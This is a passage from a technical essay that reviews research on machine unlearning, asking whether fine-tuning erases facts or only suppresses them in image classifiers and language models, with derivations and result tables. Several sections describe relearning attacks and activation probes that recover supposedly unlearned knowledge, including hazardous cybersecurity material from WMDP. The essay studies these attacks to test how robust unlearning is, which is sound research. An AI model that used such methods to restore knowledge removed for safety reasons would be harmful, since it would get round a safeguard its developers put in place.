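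Erasing $m$ facts also does cumulative damage to another fact, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt m$ if the overlaps have random signs and in proportion to $m$ if the signs are all the same. In the second case, erasing a hundred facts that each overlap fact $i$ by 0.1 in both key and value would remove fact $i$'s whole signal.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured key overlap in Qwen2.5-7B, using the activations at the last token of a name. The average overlap between different subjects was only 0.04, but it rose to around 0.5 for similar ones, such as the iPhone 11 and iPhone 16. When they edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it said much the same about the iPhone 11. Such an edit adds a competing answer, which can damage neighbouring facts more than subtraction does. In the illustration, adding $2\,uk_j^\top$ gives $u$ a score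 of 1 on any fact with a key overlap of 0.5, which ties it with the right answer.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 11 models after rescaling the keys to even out their common directions. Most overlaps were close to zero, especially in larger models, but a few were very large. In GPT-J's first layer, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, so an edit there to one man's native language would also change the other's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had an overlap of 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same characters, and the keys in the first layer contain little information about the earlier ones. If so, the same pairs may be easier to separate in later layers.

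Ordinary unlearning seems to involve more overlap between facts than these measurements suggest. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, measured by the cosine between the weight updates for the two facts. For one token and one matrix, a gradient update is an outer product, so this cosine is an overlap of activations times an overlap of gradients, the same kind of product as $\rho\sigma$. They show activations at the word "is", just before the answer, where sentences about France and Spain look much alike. Liu and colleagues measured at the name, where subjects differ most. The damage to other facts may therefore depend heavily on where in the sentence gradient descent makes its changes.

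Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, tested the effect of overlap in real unlearning runs. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make Llama and Qwen models forget a set of entities, then asked the models about entities outside that set. Scores on those other entities fell by 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the two groups overlapped strongly in at least one layer, compared with 0.052 when the forgotten entities were a random set of the same size. The comparison doesn't control for how thoroughly the models forgot each set, so overlap may not account for all of the difference.

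### The cost of sparing a neighbour

Overlap need not cause damage if the update can be aimed between the keys. Suppose training has made a memory return exactly $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$. To erase $v_1$ without affecting the answer to $k_2$, subtract

$$v_1\,\frac{(k_1-\rho k_2)^\top}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is $v_1$ for $k_1$ and zero for $k_2$, and the remaining memory contains no trace of $v_1$. The update gets longer as the keys overlap more. Its length is $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.15 for an overlap of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. If the keys are identical, no such update exists.

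In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) derived the same factor as the minimum by which a linear map must stretch some activations to delete one direction and preserve another. They also tested a case where doing both is impossible, using a small network that stored two features, A and B, as opposite directions on one axis. Deleting that axis removed B but more than doubled the error on A. Training only the output stage to suppress B left A unharmed but only hid B. After suppression, the network had a 50% chance of ranking an input with B above one without it. That chance rose to 82% when the researchers restored a single number, the output's bias.

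When Samanta and colleagues let the rest of the network train as well, restoring the bias no longer helped. A simple probe found almost no trace of B, though more flexible predictors still detected some. B faded partly because a leftover feature interferes with the others that share its space, so training on the other outputs pushes it out. In this network, crowding made erasure more likely, the opposite of what premise 4 would suggest.

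With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, an update can spare at most 999 other keys exactly, so it will disturb the remaining facts to some degree. This limit is serious if many of them overlap strongly with the erased fact, but hardly matters if their overlap is close to random. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyzes the stability of training and reaches a similar conclusion, that forgetting causes collateral damage when the forget and retain data are highly coherent but can avoid it when they are not.

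### Approximate keys and values

In a real model, nobody knows $k_j$ and $v_j$ exactly. Suppose we estimate both, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the true vector. Subtracting the estimated outer product lowers the score of $v_j$ to $1-0.9\times0.9=0.19$, well below the best wrong answer. The fact looks forgotten. But the difference between the true outer product and the estimated one has length

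$$\sqrt{2-2(0.9)(0.9)}\approx0.62$$

and a suitably chosen key could still read $v_j$ with a score of 0.44. Reducing the leftover length to 0.1 would require both cosines to be about 0.997. A small error in direction is enough to turn erasure into suppression.

Paraphrases raise the same problem. If training has made a reworded question score 1 as well, and its key has a cosine of $q$ with $k_j$, then subtracting $v_jk_j^\top$ leaves the reworded question with a score of $1-q$. Liu and colleagues found cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 between different wordings, which would leave about 0.1. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that the cosine in GPT-J falls from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. At 0.50, half the score remains, and the right answer would usually still score highest. The drop also affected their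 edits. A new fact written into layer 5 carried over to 92.5% of reworded questions, but one written into layer 20 carried over to only 31.7%.

We can avoid this problem by erasing the fact without knowing its value. Subtracting $(Wk_j)k_j^\top$ removes whatever the memory returns for $k_j$, including every trace of $v_j$. In the illustration, this moves the weights a distance of $\sqrt{1+N/d}\approx3.3$, or 3.3% of their norm, and disturbs other facts by only about 0.003. In a language model, however, the key mostly identifies the subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that two facts about the same subject have keys with a cosine close to 1 in GPT-J. Removing everything stored under Merkel's key would therefore erase facts about her career as well as her mother tongue. To erase only the language, we would need to know which part of the value represents it.

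### Nonlinear layers

Real layers are also nonlinear, which makes the effect of an update harder to calculate but doesn't by itself rule out subtracting a fact. Nichani and colleagues extended their storage result to two-layer networks, and in the version they sketch, the output matrix is still a sum with one term per fact. In a trained transformer, though, training adjusts all the layers to all the facts together, and changing one layer alters the keys that later layers receive.

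Facts may also depend on one another. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and found that its activations formed rings too. They edited single facts with ROME. Accuracy on facts from a different ring fell by about 2 percentage points when they replaced the right answer with the next entity on the ring, and by 67 points when they replaced it with one two steps away, which also broke up the ring in the activations. Most of this damage could come from forcing a false answer into a consistent structure, which erasure would not do. But correcting the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, so a short, targeted edit can do widespread harm even when the new answer fits.

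### Three claims after the calculation

Shared weights and redundant copies don't by themselves make it impossible for a small update to erase a fact. In the illustration, all the facts share all the weights and each can have several copies, yet a small update erases one fact exactly, with almost no damage. Real models might have some other property that makes such erasure impossible, but a defender of premise 4 would have to identify it.

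The claim that erasing a fact damages others that share its weights holds only for some facts. It is strongest when the facts' keys and values both overlap heavily, as they may for closely related hazardous and harmless biology, and weak for facts about distinct subjects. When the overlap is high but incomplete, a larger update in the right direction can avoid some of the damage.

The calculation supports the tendency claim most strongly. Erasure requires changing every copy in the right direction and by an amount very close to 1. Many other updates of similar length also stop the memory from giving the right answer, and the usual objectives don't favour the one that erases the fact.

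## Does moving the weights further make forgetting last?

If unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it because the weights barely move, moving them further should make forgetting last. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed this in May 2025 and kept it in their January 2026 revision. They tested it on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, so they could compare every unlearned network with one that had never seen that data.

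### Forgetting unusual pictures

The main network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. Siddiqui and colleagues trained it for 300 passes through CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures, all of airplanes in some runs and from every class in others. The retain set was the other 49,500.

They chose atypical pictures, because an oracle recognises ordinary airplanes whether or not it has trained on them, which leaves nothing to unlearn. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe this dependence on having seen an example with a memorization score, which goes back to Feldman:

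$$\text{mem}(x)=P(\text{right on }x\mid\text{trained with }x)-P(\text{right on }x\mid\text{trained without }x)$$

The original network classified nearly all the unusual airplanes correctly and the oracle slightly under half, so perfect unlearning would leave accuracy near 50% rather than zero.

Each unlearning method ran for 100 passes. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the result for ten passes on the retain set, either alone or with 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, and measured accuracy on 400 forgotten pictures that they had held back. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone undid several methods, including random relabelling, SCRUB (which pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones) and Circuit Breakers (which does much the same to its activations). Accuracy rose from near 50% to nearly 100% for each of these methods, while the oracle's hardly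 changed. The retained pictures can't have taught the network the forgotten ones, or the oracle would have learned them too.

A simple privacy test, which uses the network's loss to predict whether a picture was in the training set, failed to detect most of this. It detected random relabelling, with 94.8% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 51.6% for SCRUB and 55.0% for Circuit Breakers, close to guessing and to the oracle's 52.2%.

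### Distance and barriers in the image classifiers

The methods that failed the relearning test had moved the weights least. In the group's plot, random relabelling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers seem to have moved them the shortest distance, L1 regularization (which pushes weights towards zero) further, and weight decay (which shrinks every weight a little at each step) furthest. L1 regularization and weight decay resisted relearning better. Fine-tuning on the retain set without any such pressure on the weights didn't make the network forget at all.

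Siddiqui and colleagues also measured accuracy along the straight line from the original network to each of the others. They found no barrier between the original and the SCRUB network, but they found barriers between the original and the networks that had unlearned with weight decay or L1 regularization. They also found a high barrier between the original and the oracle, although both started from the same random weights. That barrier may have nothing to do with the missing pictures, since Frankle and colleagues found barriers between networks trained on identical data.

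These barriers may also be partly an artefact of batch normalization, which ResNet-18 uses to rescale each layer's activations by their typical size. Siddiqui and colleagues averaged the two networks' stored sizes along with their weights, but the averaged sizes may not match the activations of the averaged network.

### Three ways to move further

Ranking existing methods can't show that distance itself matters, because they differ in many other ways. So the group built three methods to separate the new network from the old one.

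One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The noise alone moves the network by about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx66$. Another rewards distance directly. With $L_R$ for the loss on the retain set and λ for the strength of the reward, it minimizes

$$L_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|$$

The third builds a loss barrier, using the approach of Lubana and colleagues. It raises the loss of the network halfway between the old weights and the new ones, on retained and forgotten pictures together:

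$$L_R(\theta)-0.001\,L_{R\cup F}\!\left(\frac{\theta+\theta_0}{2}\right)$$

The noise and distance methods moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning best. The barrier method raised a larger barrier than the others but moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that how far the weights move predicts resistance more reliably than barriers do. They suspect that the barrier method falls short because it acts on the network's outputs and affects the weights only indirectly.

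Noise also works much faster than weight decay, as these results for the unusual airplanes show. Relearning here used only retained pictures.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten pictures, before → after relearning | Test pictures, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5% → 99.3% | 92.5% → 93.4% |
| Weight decay | 50 | 60.0% → 82.2% | 90.3% → 93.1% |
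| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 88.2% → 92.8% |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 84.5% → 90.1% |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 86.0% → 89.6% |

This pattern fits the distance explanation, because noise moves the weights most of the way at once, while weight decay needs many passes. But the noisy networks still recovered to about 60%, above the oracle. Some of that rise may come from the networks getting better at recognising pictures in general, since their accuracy on test pictures also rose by several points. A generally better network will recognise more unusual airplanes.

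The table also shows that, after relearning, the noisy networks got about 90% of test pictures right, compared with nearly 94% for the network that had forgotten nothing. Across the study, the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

The results mostly held up on other networks and pictures. On ResNet-34, a larger network, the distance reward no longer protected against relearning when the researchers reused the settings from ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the barrier method did resist relearning well. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, the distance reward left accuracy on the forgotten pictures at 84.4%, hardly lower than SCRUB's 85.7%. Relearning then lowered that accuracy to 73.9% but raised SCRUB's to 93.4%, while the oracle's stayed between 64% and 68%. The Imagenette percentages are consistent with a test on only 77 pictures, and the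 study ran each experiment once.

### Forgetting by neglect

Neither the noise method nor the distance reward uses the forget set. Both disturb the whole network, while training on the retain set preserves whatever the retained pictures depend on. The network forgets the pictures in the forget set because no training preserves what they alone depend on.

This suggests that the network forgets because of where its weights move, and that distance is only a sign that they have moved there. The retain term limits movement in directions that matter for retained pictures, so the distance reward would push the weights in other directions, including those that held the forgotten pictures.

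Noise may work more like a partial restart. A common rule for random starting weights gives ResNet-18's largest layers a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(9\times512)}\approx0.02$, the same as the noise. Later work goes further in this direction. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, mix a small share of fresh random weights into the network at every step:

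$$\theta_t=\alpha\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}-\eta\,\nabla L_R+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_F$$

The first two terms shrink the old weights and add noise, and the last two train on the retain set and apply gradient ascent to the forget set. Their measure of success adds up the extra loss on the forget set during relearning, so a network that relearns slowly scores higher. They report better resistance to relearning than existing methods in image classification and image generation. Their theory is less persuasive because they prove only an upper limit on the relearning delay, and raising that limit allows slower relearning without guaranteeing it.

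### A score for where the update falls

Chen and colleagues (August 2026) argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move. Their Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) score measures whether an update changes weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

In a weight matrix, $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ on its way to output $i$. Let $x_j^F$ and $x_j^R$ be the typical size of that input on forget text and on retain text. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight's importance to each set is

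$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^F}{x_j^R},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^R}{x_j^F}$$

With $D_{ij}=(\Delta W_{ij})^2$ for the squared change in each weight, the score is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

where each cosine treats all the entries as one long vector. Take two weights of equal size. The input to one is three times as strong on forget text as on retain text, and the input to the other is three times as weak. An update to the first weight alone scores 0.88, an update to the second alone scores −0.88, and an equal change to both scores 0. Multiplying an update by ten doesn't change its score, so FRAG ignores distance entirely.

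Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect such a score to predict relearning. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to input $j$, so if retained text never activates that input, fine-tuning on retained text can't change the weight, and unlearning's change to it will survive. They note the argument is weaker when the relearning data include forgotten text, which activates those inputs again.

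The relearning runs used a version of Adam, which weakens the protection further because a weight with a small but steady gradient can move as fast as one with a large gradient. Only inputs very close to zero would give lasting protection.

Squaring the change also discards its sign. In the 10,000-fact memory from the previous section, subtracting $v_jk_j^\top$ erases a fact and adding it strengthens that fact, but both updates get the same FRAG score. A high score can show that an update is in a promising place, but not that it erased anything.

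### Distance and FRAG as predictors

Chen and colleagues compared both measures with recovery on TOFU, using 30 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU and two pruning methods. To test recovery, they retrained the models on the forget and retain data together. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of −1 would mean models with higher scores always recovered less, and 0 would mean no relationship.

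| Models | Distance | FRAG | Distance, without their own method | FRAG, without their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3B | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last two columns leave out Forget-Retain Pruning, which they designed on the same principle as FRAG and which might otherwise flatter the score.

NPO and RMU show most simply why distance falls short. On the 3B model they moved the weights about equally far. But after relearning on forget and retain data, the extraction score rose by 0.70 for RMU and by only 0.20 for NPO. (With retain data alone, neither rose by more than 0.07 on average.)

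FRAG also ranked RMU and NPO in the wrong order, scoring RMU slightly higher on both model sizes although the RMU models relearned far more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG only coarsely distinguishes methods that make small changes to most of the weights. It is much better at separating those methods from pruning.

The published FRAG correlations also can't be reproduced from the distances, FRAG scores and recovery figures that Chen and colleagues list for individual models, although the distance correlations can. With Forget-Retain Pruning excluded, the listed scores give a correlation of about −0.3 instead of −0.74, and rounding in the list could bring that to about −0.4 at most. On these figures, FRAG still predicts recovery better than distance does, but by much less.

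In the same list, the correlation between distance and recovery is about +0.4 among the 18 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO or RMU, so the models that moved further tended to relearn more. Larger forget sets could explain this, because they lengthen the update and leave more to relearn. FRAG's correlation for these models is about +0.1. Neither measure helps much in choosing among ordinary fine-tuning methods.

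*Measure, Don't Optimize*, also from August 2026, tries to predict relearning by scoring how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is before relearning starts. It reports a correlation of +0.35 between that score and later recovery across unlearned models, but predictions for individual facts were close to random.

### Directions that resist relearning

Evidence from activations also suggests that where a change is made matters more than how far the weights move. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the few components that accounted for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed less of the change along minor components.

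Their simplified analysis of training explains why. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, then after $T$ relearning steps the share of the change that relearning has reversed is approximately

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse by the same share. Two updates that change the activations equally can therefore last for very different times.

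Using this to improve unlearning proved harder. Xiao and colleagues changed RMU so that its loss ignored the dominant components, then ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy after relearning was 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for ordinary RMU and 57.6% for the original model. The change helped much more when combined with Sondej and Yang's method, which filters the dominant components out of the gradients. Accuracy after relearning was then 43.3%, compared with 50.5% for RMU with the gradient filter alone.

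### Forget-Retain Pruning and its cost

Chen and colleagues turned their principle into a method that involves no training. Forget-Retain Pruning ranks the weights in each row of the MLP matrices by

$$S_{ij}=\text{rank}(\mathcal F_{ij})-\beta\,\text{rank}(\mathcal R_{ij})+\lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

and sets the top 3% to zero. A larger β gives more protection to weights that the retain set needs, and the last term favours large weights so that removing them has an effect.

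On the 1B model with β = 0, the extraction score was 0.055 after pruning and rose to 0.104 after relearning on forget and retain data. NPO's score after the same relearning was 0.331. But general usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the oracle. At β = 0.15, usefulness rose to 0.494, about the same as NPO's, but the extraction score after relearning also rose, to 0.201.

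To test whether distance explains this, the group compared their method with the older selective pruning after updates of almost the same length. At a distance of about 120, the extraction score rose by 0.049 during relearning with their method and by 0.144 with selective pruning, but their model was much less useful, at 0.366 against 0.499. Forget-Retain Pruning at a distance of 89, from the same experiments, is a fairer comparison with selective pruning because it left usefulness at 0.483. Its extraction score rose by 0.079. Forgetting therefore lasted better after the shorter move, with nearly the same loss of usefulness, which distance can't explain.

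However, the pruned model still contained the knowledge. The next table shows extraction scores for the largest forget set on the 1B model after increasing amounts of relearning on forget and retain data.

| Passes of relearning | Oracle | Forget-Retain Pruning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
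| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

After five passes, the pruned model had regained nearly as much as the oracle learned in ten. If pruning had removed the knowledge, the two models would have needed the same amount of training. The knowledge was therefore suppressed and slower to recover, or at best partly removed.

On Qwen2.5-14B, pruning lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and relearning on retain data didn't raise it. But the model kept more than half of its original margin over guessing, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy only to 47.9%, and relearning reversed most of that drop, but MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point.

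Chen and colleagues also ran Siddiqui and colleagues' barrier test on TOFU. They found no barrier on the line between the original 1B model and any of 42 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or Forget-Retain Pruning. This is more direct evidence for premise 2 than the paths between pairs of unlearned models. A model can also resist relearning comparatively well without a barrier. Models unlearned with selective pruning did have barriers, but they relearned more than those from Forget-Retain Pruning.

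### Damage that looks like resistance

A badly damaged model may relearn little because it can no longer learn or answer much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) evaluated 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned on WMDP. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, while the accuracy of the RMU model rose by 27 percentage points. Distance can't distinguish lasting forgetting from such damage, because destructive updates often move the weights far.

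A large weight change and a lack of recovery after fine-tuning are evidence of lasting forgetting only if the model lost the knowledge in the first place. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a Qwen2.5-14B model, moving them almost as far as in their pruned model, but the noisy model kept nearly all its cybersecurity accuracy. Fine-tuning on retain data then lowered that accuracy slightly, to 53.5%. Judged only by distance and lack of recovery, the noisy model would count as one of the most robust.

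This control added noise and then fine-tuned on retained data, which is also Siddiqui and colleagues' method. It was therefore a mild test of that method on a language model, and it erased very little. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.004, a fifth of what they used, and the fine-tuning lasted only one pass. Stronger noise would probably need far more retraining to repair.

One result that Chen and colleagues left out of their ranking fits the distance hypothesis better. GradDiff moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B by 507, the furthest of any method they list for that model. Cybersecurity accuracy fell to 24.5%, the level of guessing, and reached only 27.5% after relearning on retain data. They class this run as degenerate, yet its MMLU score was 72.6%, higher than that of their own pruned model. Its FRAG score was 0.00004, almost the lowest possible for an untargeted update. The model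 may have just learned to pick the same letter whenever a question looked like cybersecurity, which would be a crude form of suppression. Relearning on some of the questions and testing on the others, as Deeb and Roger did, would help to settle whether the knowledge was still there.

Noise can also support formal guarantees by masking the forget set's influence, rather than by moving the weights far. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the size of the starting weights and of each update, and adds noise while fine-tuning on retained data. With these limits, enough noise makes the final weights almost equally likely whether or not the original training data included the forget set. The noise has to be large compared with the difference the forget set made, and that much noise can ruin a model. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified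 Unlearning* (2026) aims to prevent this.

In the 10,000-fact memory, subtracting one fact moves the weights a distance of 1. Untargeted noise has to move them about 300, three times the norm of the whole matrix, before the memory fails on that fact, and by then most of the other answers are wrong too.

### Distance without change

Weight distance also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In each MLP of a Llama model, an "up" matrix produces values that a "down" matrix later multiplies. Doubling every weight in the up matrix and halving every weight in the down matrix leaves the output unchanged, so the model forgets nothing. If the norm of the 1B model's MLP layers is near 540, as estimated earlier, doing this throughout the model moves the weights by about 350, which is hundreds of times further than the usual unlearning updates.

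In image classifiers, batch normalization also lets some weights change scale without affecting the output. If the weights that feed a normalized layer are multiplied by ten, the layer rescales its activations and the output stays the same. Training could therefore obtain much of Siddiqui and colleagues' distance reward by enlarging the weights instead of changing the network's behavior. This might be why the reward failed on ResNet-34, although they attribute the failure to the settings. Comparing the networks' distances after rescaling each layer's weights to their original norm would show whether the weights had mostly just grown.

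Dividing by the norm of the original weights doesn't solve the problem, since the relative distance in the Llama example would still be large. A better measure would ignore rescaling that doesn't change the output, or count only weight changes that affect the output on some chosen text.

### From pictures to facts

Moving the weights further may not make language models forget facts, even if it makes image classifiers forget. Triantafillou and colleagues, a group that includes two researchers from the image study, separate two tasks that are usually both called "unlearning". Untraining removes the influence of particular training examples, so the target is a model trained without them. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, aims to remove a whole concept or behaviour, as if the model had never seen any example of it.

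Forgetting 500 unusual airplanes is untraining. Each picture mostly affects the network's answer on that picture, so the oracle doesn't learn the held-back pictures from the rest. Removing hazardous biology is unlearning in the narrower sense. Many documents teach the same facts, nobody can list them all, and the forget set may not have been in the training data. Random noise might erase the effect of a single picture but not a fact that thousands of documents reinforced.

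Relearning results can differ between image datasets. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests on image-generation models. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the oracle learned from the same training, but on celebrity faces every unlearned model recovered more.

The retain set makes the biggest difference. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it contained every training picture except the ones to forget, so it protected nearly everything the network was supposed to keep. For a language model, the equivalent would be all the pretraining data except the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model to copy the unlearned one instead of repairing the damaged weights, but this also needs data that cover whatever the copy should know. A typical retain set has only a few thousand examples, so noise or a distance reward strong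 enough to erase pretrained facts would also erase whatever else those examples don't cover.

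## Is the obstacle the distance moved or what the training rewards?

The obstacle may be the training objective rather than the distance the weights move. Most unlearning objectives score only the model's outputs, so once the outputs look right, training does nothing more to remove the knowledge still stored in the weights. If that is the obstacle, moving the weights further with the same objective wouldn't help.

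### How the gradient dies out

Suppose we want the model to give each possible next token $k$ the probability $q_k$, and it currently gives $p_k$. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree:

$$L=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\theta}$$

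Here $z_k$ is the score from which the model computes the probability of token $k$. Once $p=q$, no weight receives any gradient, whatever it stores. A weight that has stopped affecting the output also gets no gradient, even while the outputs are still far from their target, because its factor $\partial z_k/\partial\theta$ is zero.

Both effects appear in the two-weight model used earlier, in which a store $s$ holds the answer $y$ (+1 or −1) and a gate $g$ lets it through, so that the output is $gs$. Start with $s=2y$ and $g=0.5$, and train the output towards zero by minimizing $(gs)^2$. The gradients are

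$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=2g^2s,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}=2gs^2$$

At the start, the gate's gradient is four times the size of the store's, and the ratio grows as the gate closes. If the steps are small, $s^2-g^2$ stays at 3.75 throughout, so when the gate reaches zero, the store keeps its original sign and has a size of $\sqrt{3.75}\approx1.94$. Both gradients are then zero, so further training changes nothing. The update has a length of about 0.5, while erasing the store would have taken an update of length 2.

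The outcome depends on the relative starting sizes of the two weights. If both start at a size of 1, they shrink towards zero together, and if the gate starts larger than the store, training erases the store. Gradient descent on outputs can erase a fact, but only when the gate happens to start at least as large as the store.

Gradient ascent has no target, so it never stops, which makes the problem worse in this model. Once the gate turns negative, the same training makes the store grow. By the time the gate reaches −1, the store's size is 2.18, larger than at the start.

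In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) also saw gradients shrink markedly late in real unlearning runs. They suspect that unlearning makes the circuits behind a skill dormant, after which gradient descent can no longer locate them. When they rescaled every unlearning gradient to the same length, a tiny model that had unlearned Python had a loss of 8.51 on Python code after relearning, compared with 4.80 without rescaling. But rescaling also keeps the weights moving, so this result fits the distance explanation too.

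Another of their experiments fits the dormancy idea more closely. They trained a copy of the model on the forget set, which should reactivate the circuits, and applied the copy's unlearning gradients to the main model. This made forgetting last longer in several tests, though not all. Gradients computed once from the original model, in which the circuits were still active, worked about as well early in the run but then became outdated.

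### Hidden answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved that outputs and activations can come apart completely. Their argument uses the last step of a language model, which turns the final activations $R$ into a score for each token. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving the activations along some direction $v$ raises all the scores equally, nothing stored along $v$ shows in the output. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $C$ the text so far, $Z$ the next token and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for each answer. Under some assumptions about noise,

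$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S),\qquad I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where ε measures how unequally a step along $v$ changes the scores, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely the positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along $v$. With ε at zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer, but the activations can hold any amount of information about it. The theorem establishes that this can happen, not that training brings it about.

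Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether unlearned answers could still be recovered from a model's internal activations. For each layer, they trained a new output layer on its activations using part of the forget set, then tested it on the rest. One question was what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party. After unlearning with NPO, SimNPO and a variant designed to resist relearning, the 7B models answered 2004, 2000 and 2001 respectively. New output layers trained on activations from a few layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005, for all three models. The researchers found substantial leakage of this kind on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

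### Matching an oracle

Perhaps these objectives fail only because they train the model toward the wrong outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that deletion should be judged by comparison with an oracle, not by how unlikely forbidden text becomes, because the oracle may still give similar text some probability. The best possible output objective would therefore train the model to copy the oracle's outputs.

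In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages, using the KL divergence as the loss. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. In a second setting, with models of 300 million weights, the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

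Both students matched the oracle closely, with a KL divergence near zero. The team then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates. At every learning rate, the student that started with the knowledge regained it much faster than the oracle learned it. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

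Fine-tuning on Korean can't by itself explain the gap in relearning speed, because it teaches Korean to all three models. Any small mismatch left between student and oracle can't explain the gap either, because the student that started from random weights had one too and still relearned slowly.

The short length of typical unlearning runs does not explain the result here. The arithmetic students trained for up to 1,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0007, seventy times the rate in the MUSE experiments. This schedule turned the other student from random weights into a working copy of the oracle, so it also gave the student that already had the knowledge enough training to move far from its starting weights. Lee and Foote's team did not report how far that student's weights moved. The arithmetic runs used no weight decay, so nothing in training would have shrunk weights that had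 stopped affecting the output.

It is less certain how well this carries over to facts. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, and languages and arithmetic operations are skills that many examples share. A rare fact might occupy fewer weights and be easier to erase, or it might just as easily go dormant.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Nobody has an oracle for a real model, so the team used an ordinary unlearned model instead. They made a model unlearn Korean with one of three methods, then trained a new student, starting from random weights, to copy the unlearned model. This is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller models.

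A fresh student can only pick up what the teacher's outputs reveal. If its starting weights and the texts it trains on don't depend on the answer $Y$ to some factual question, then

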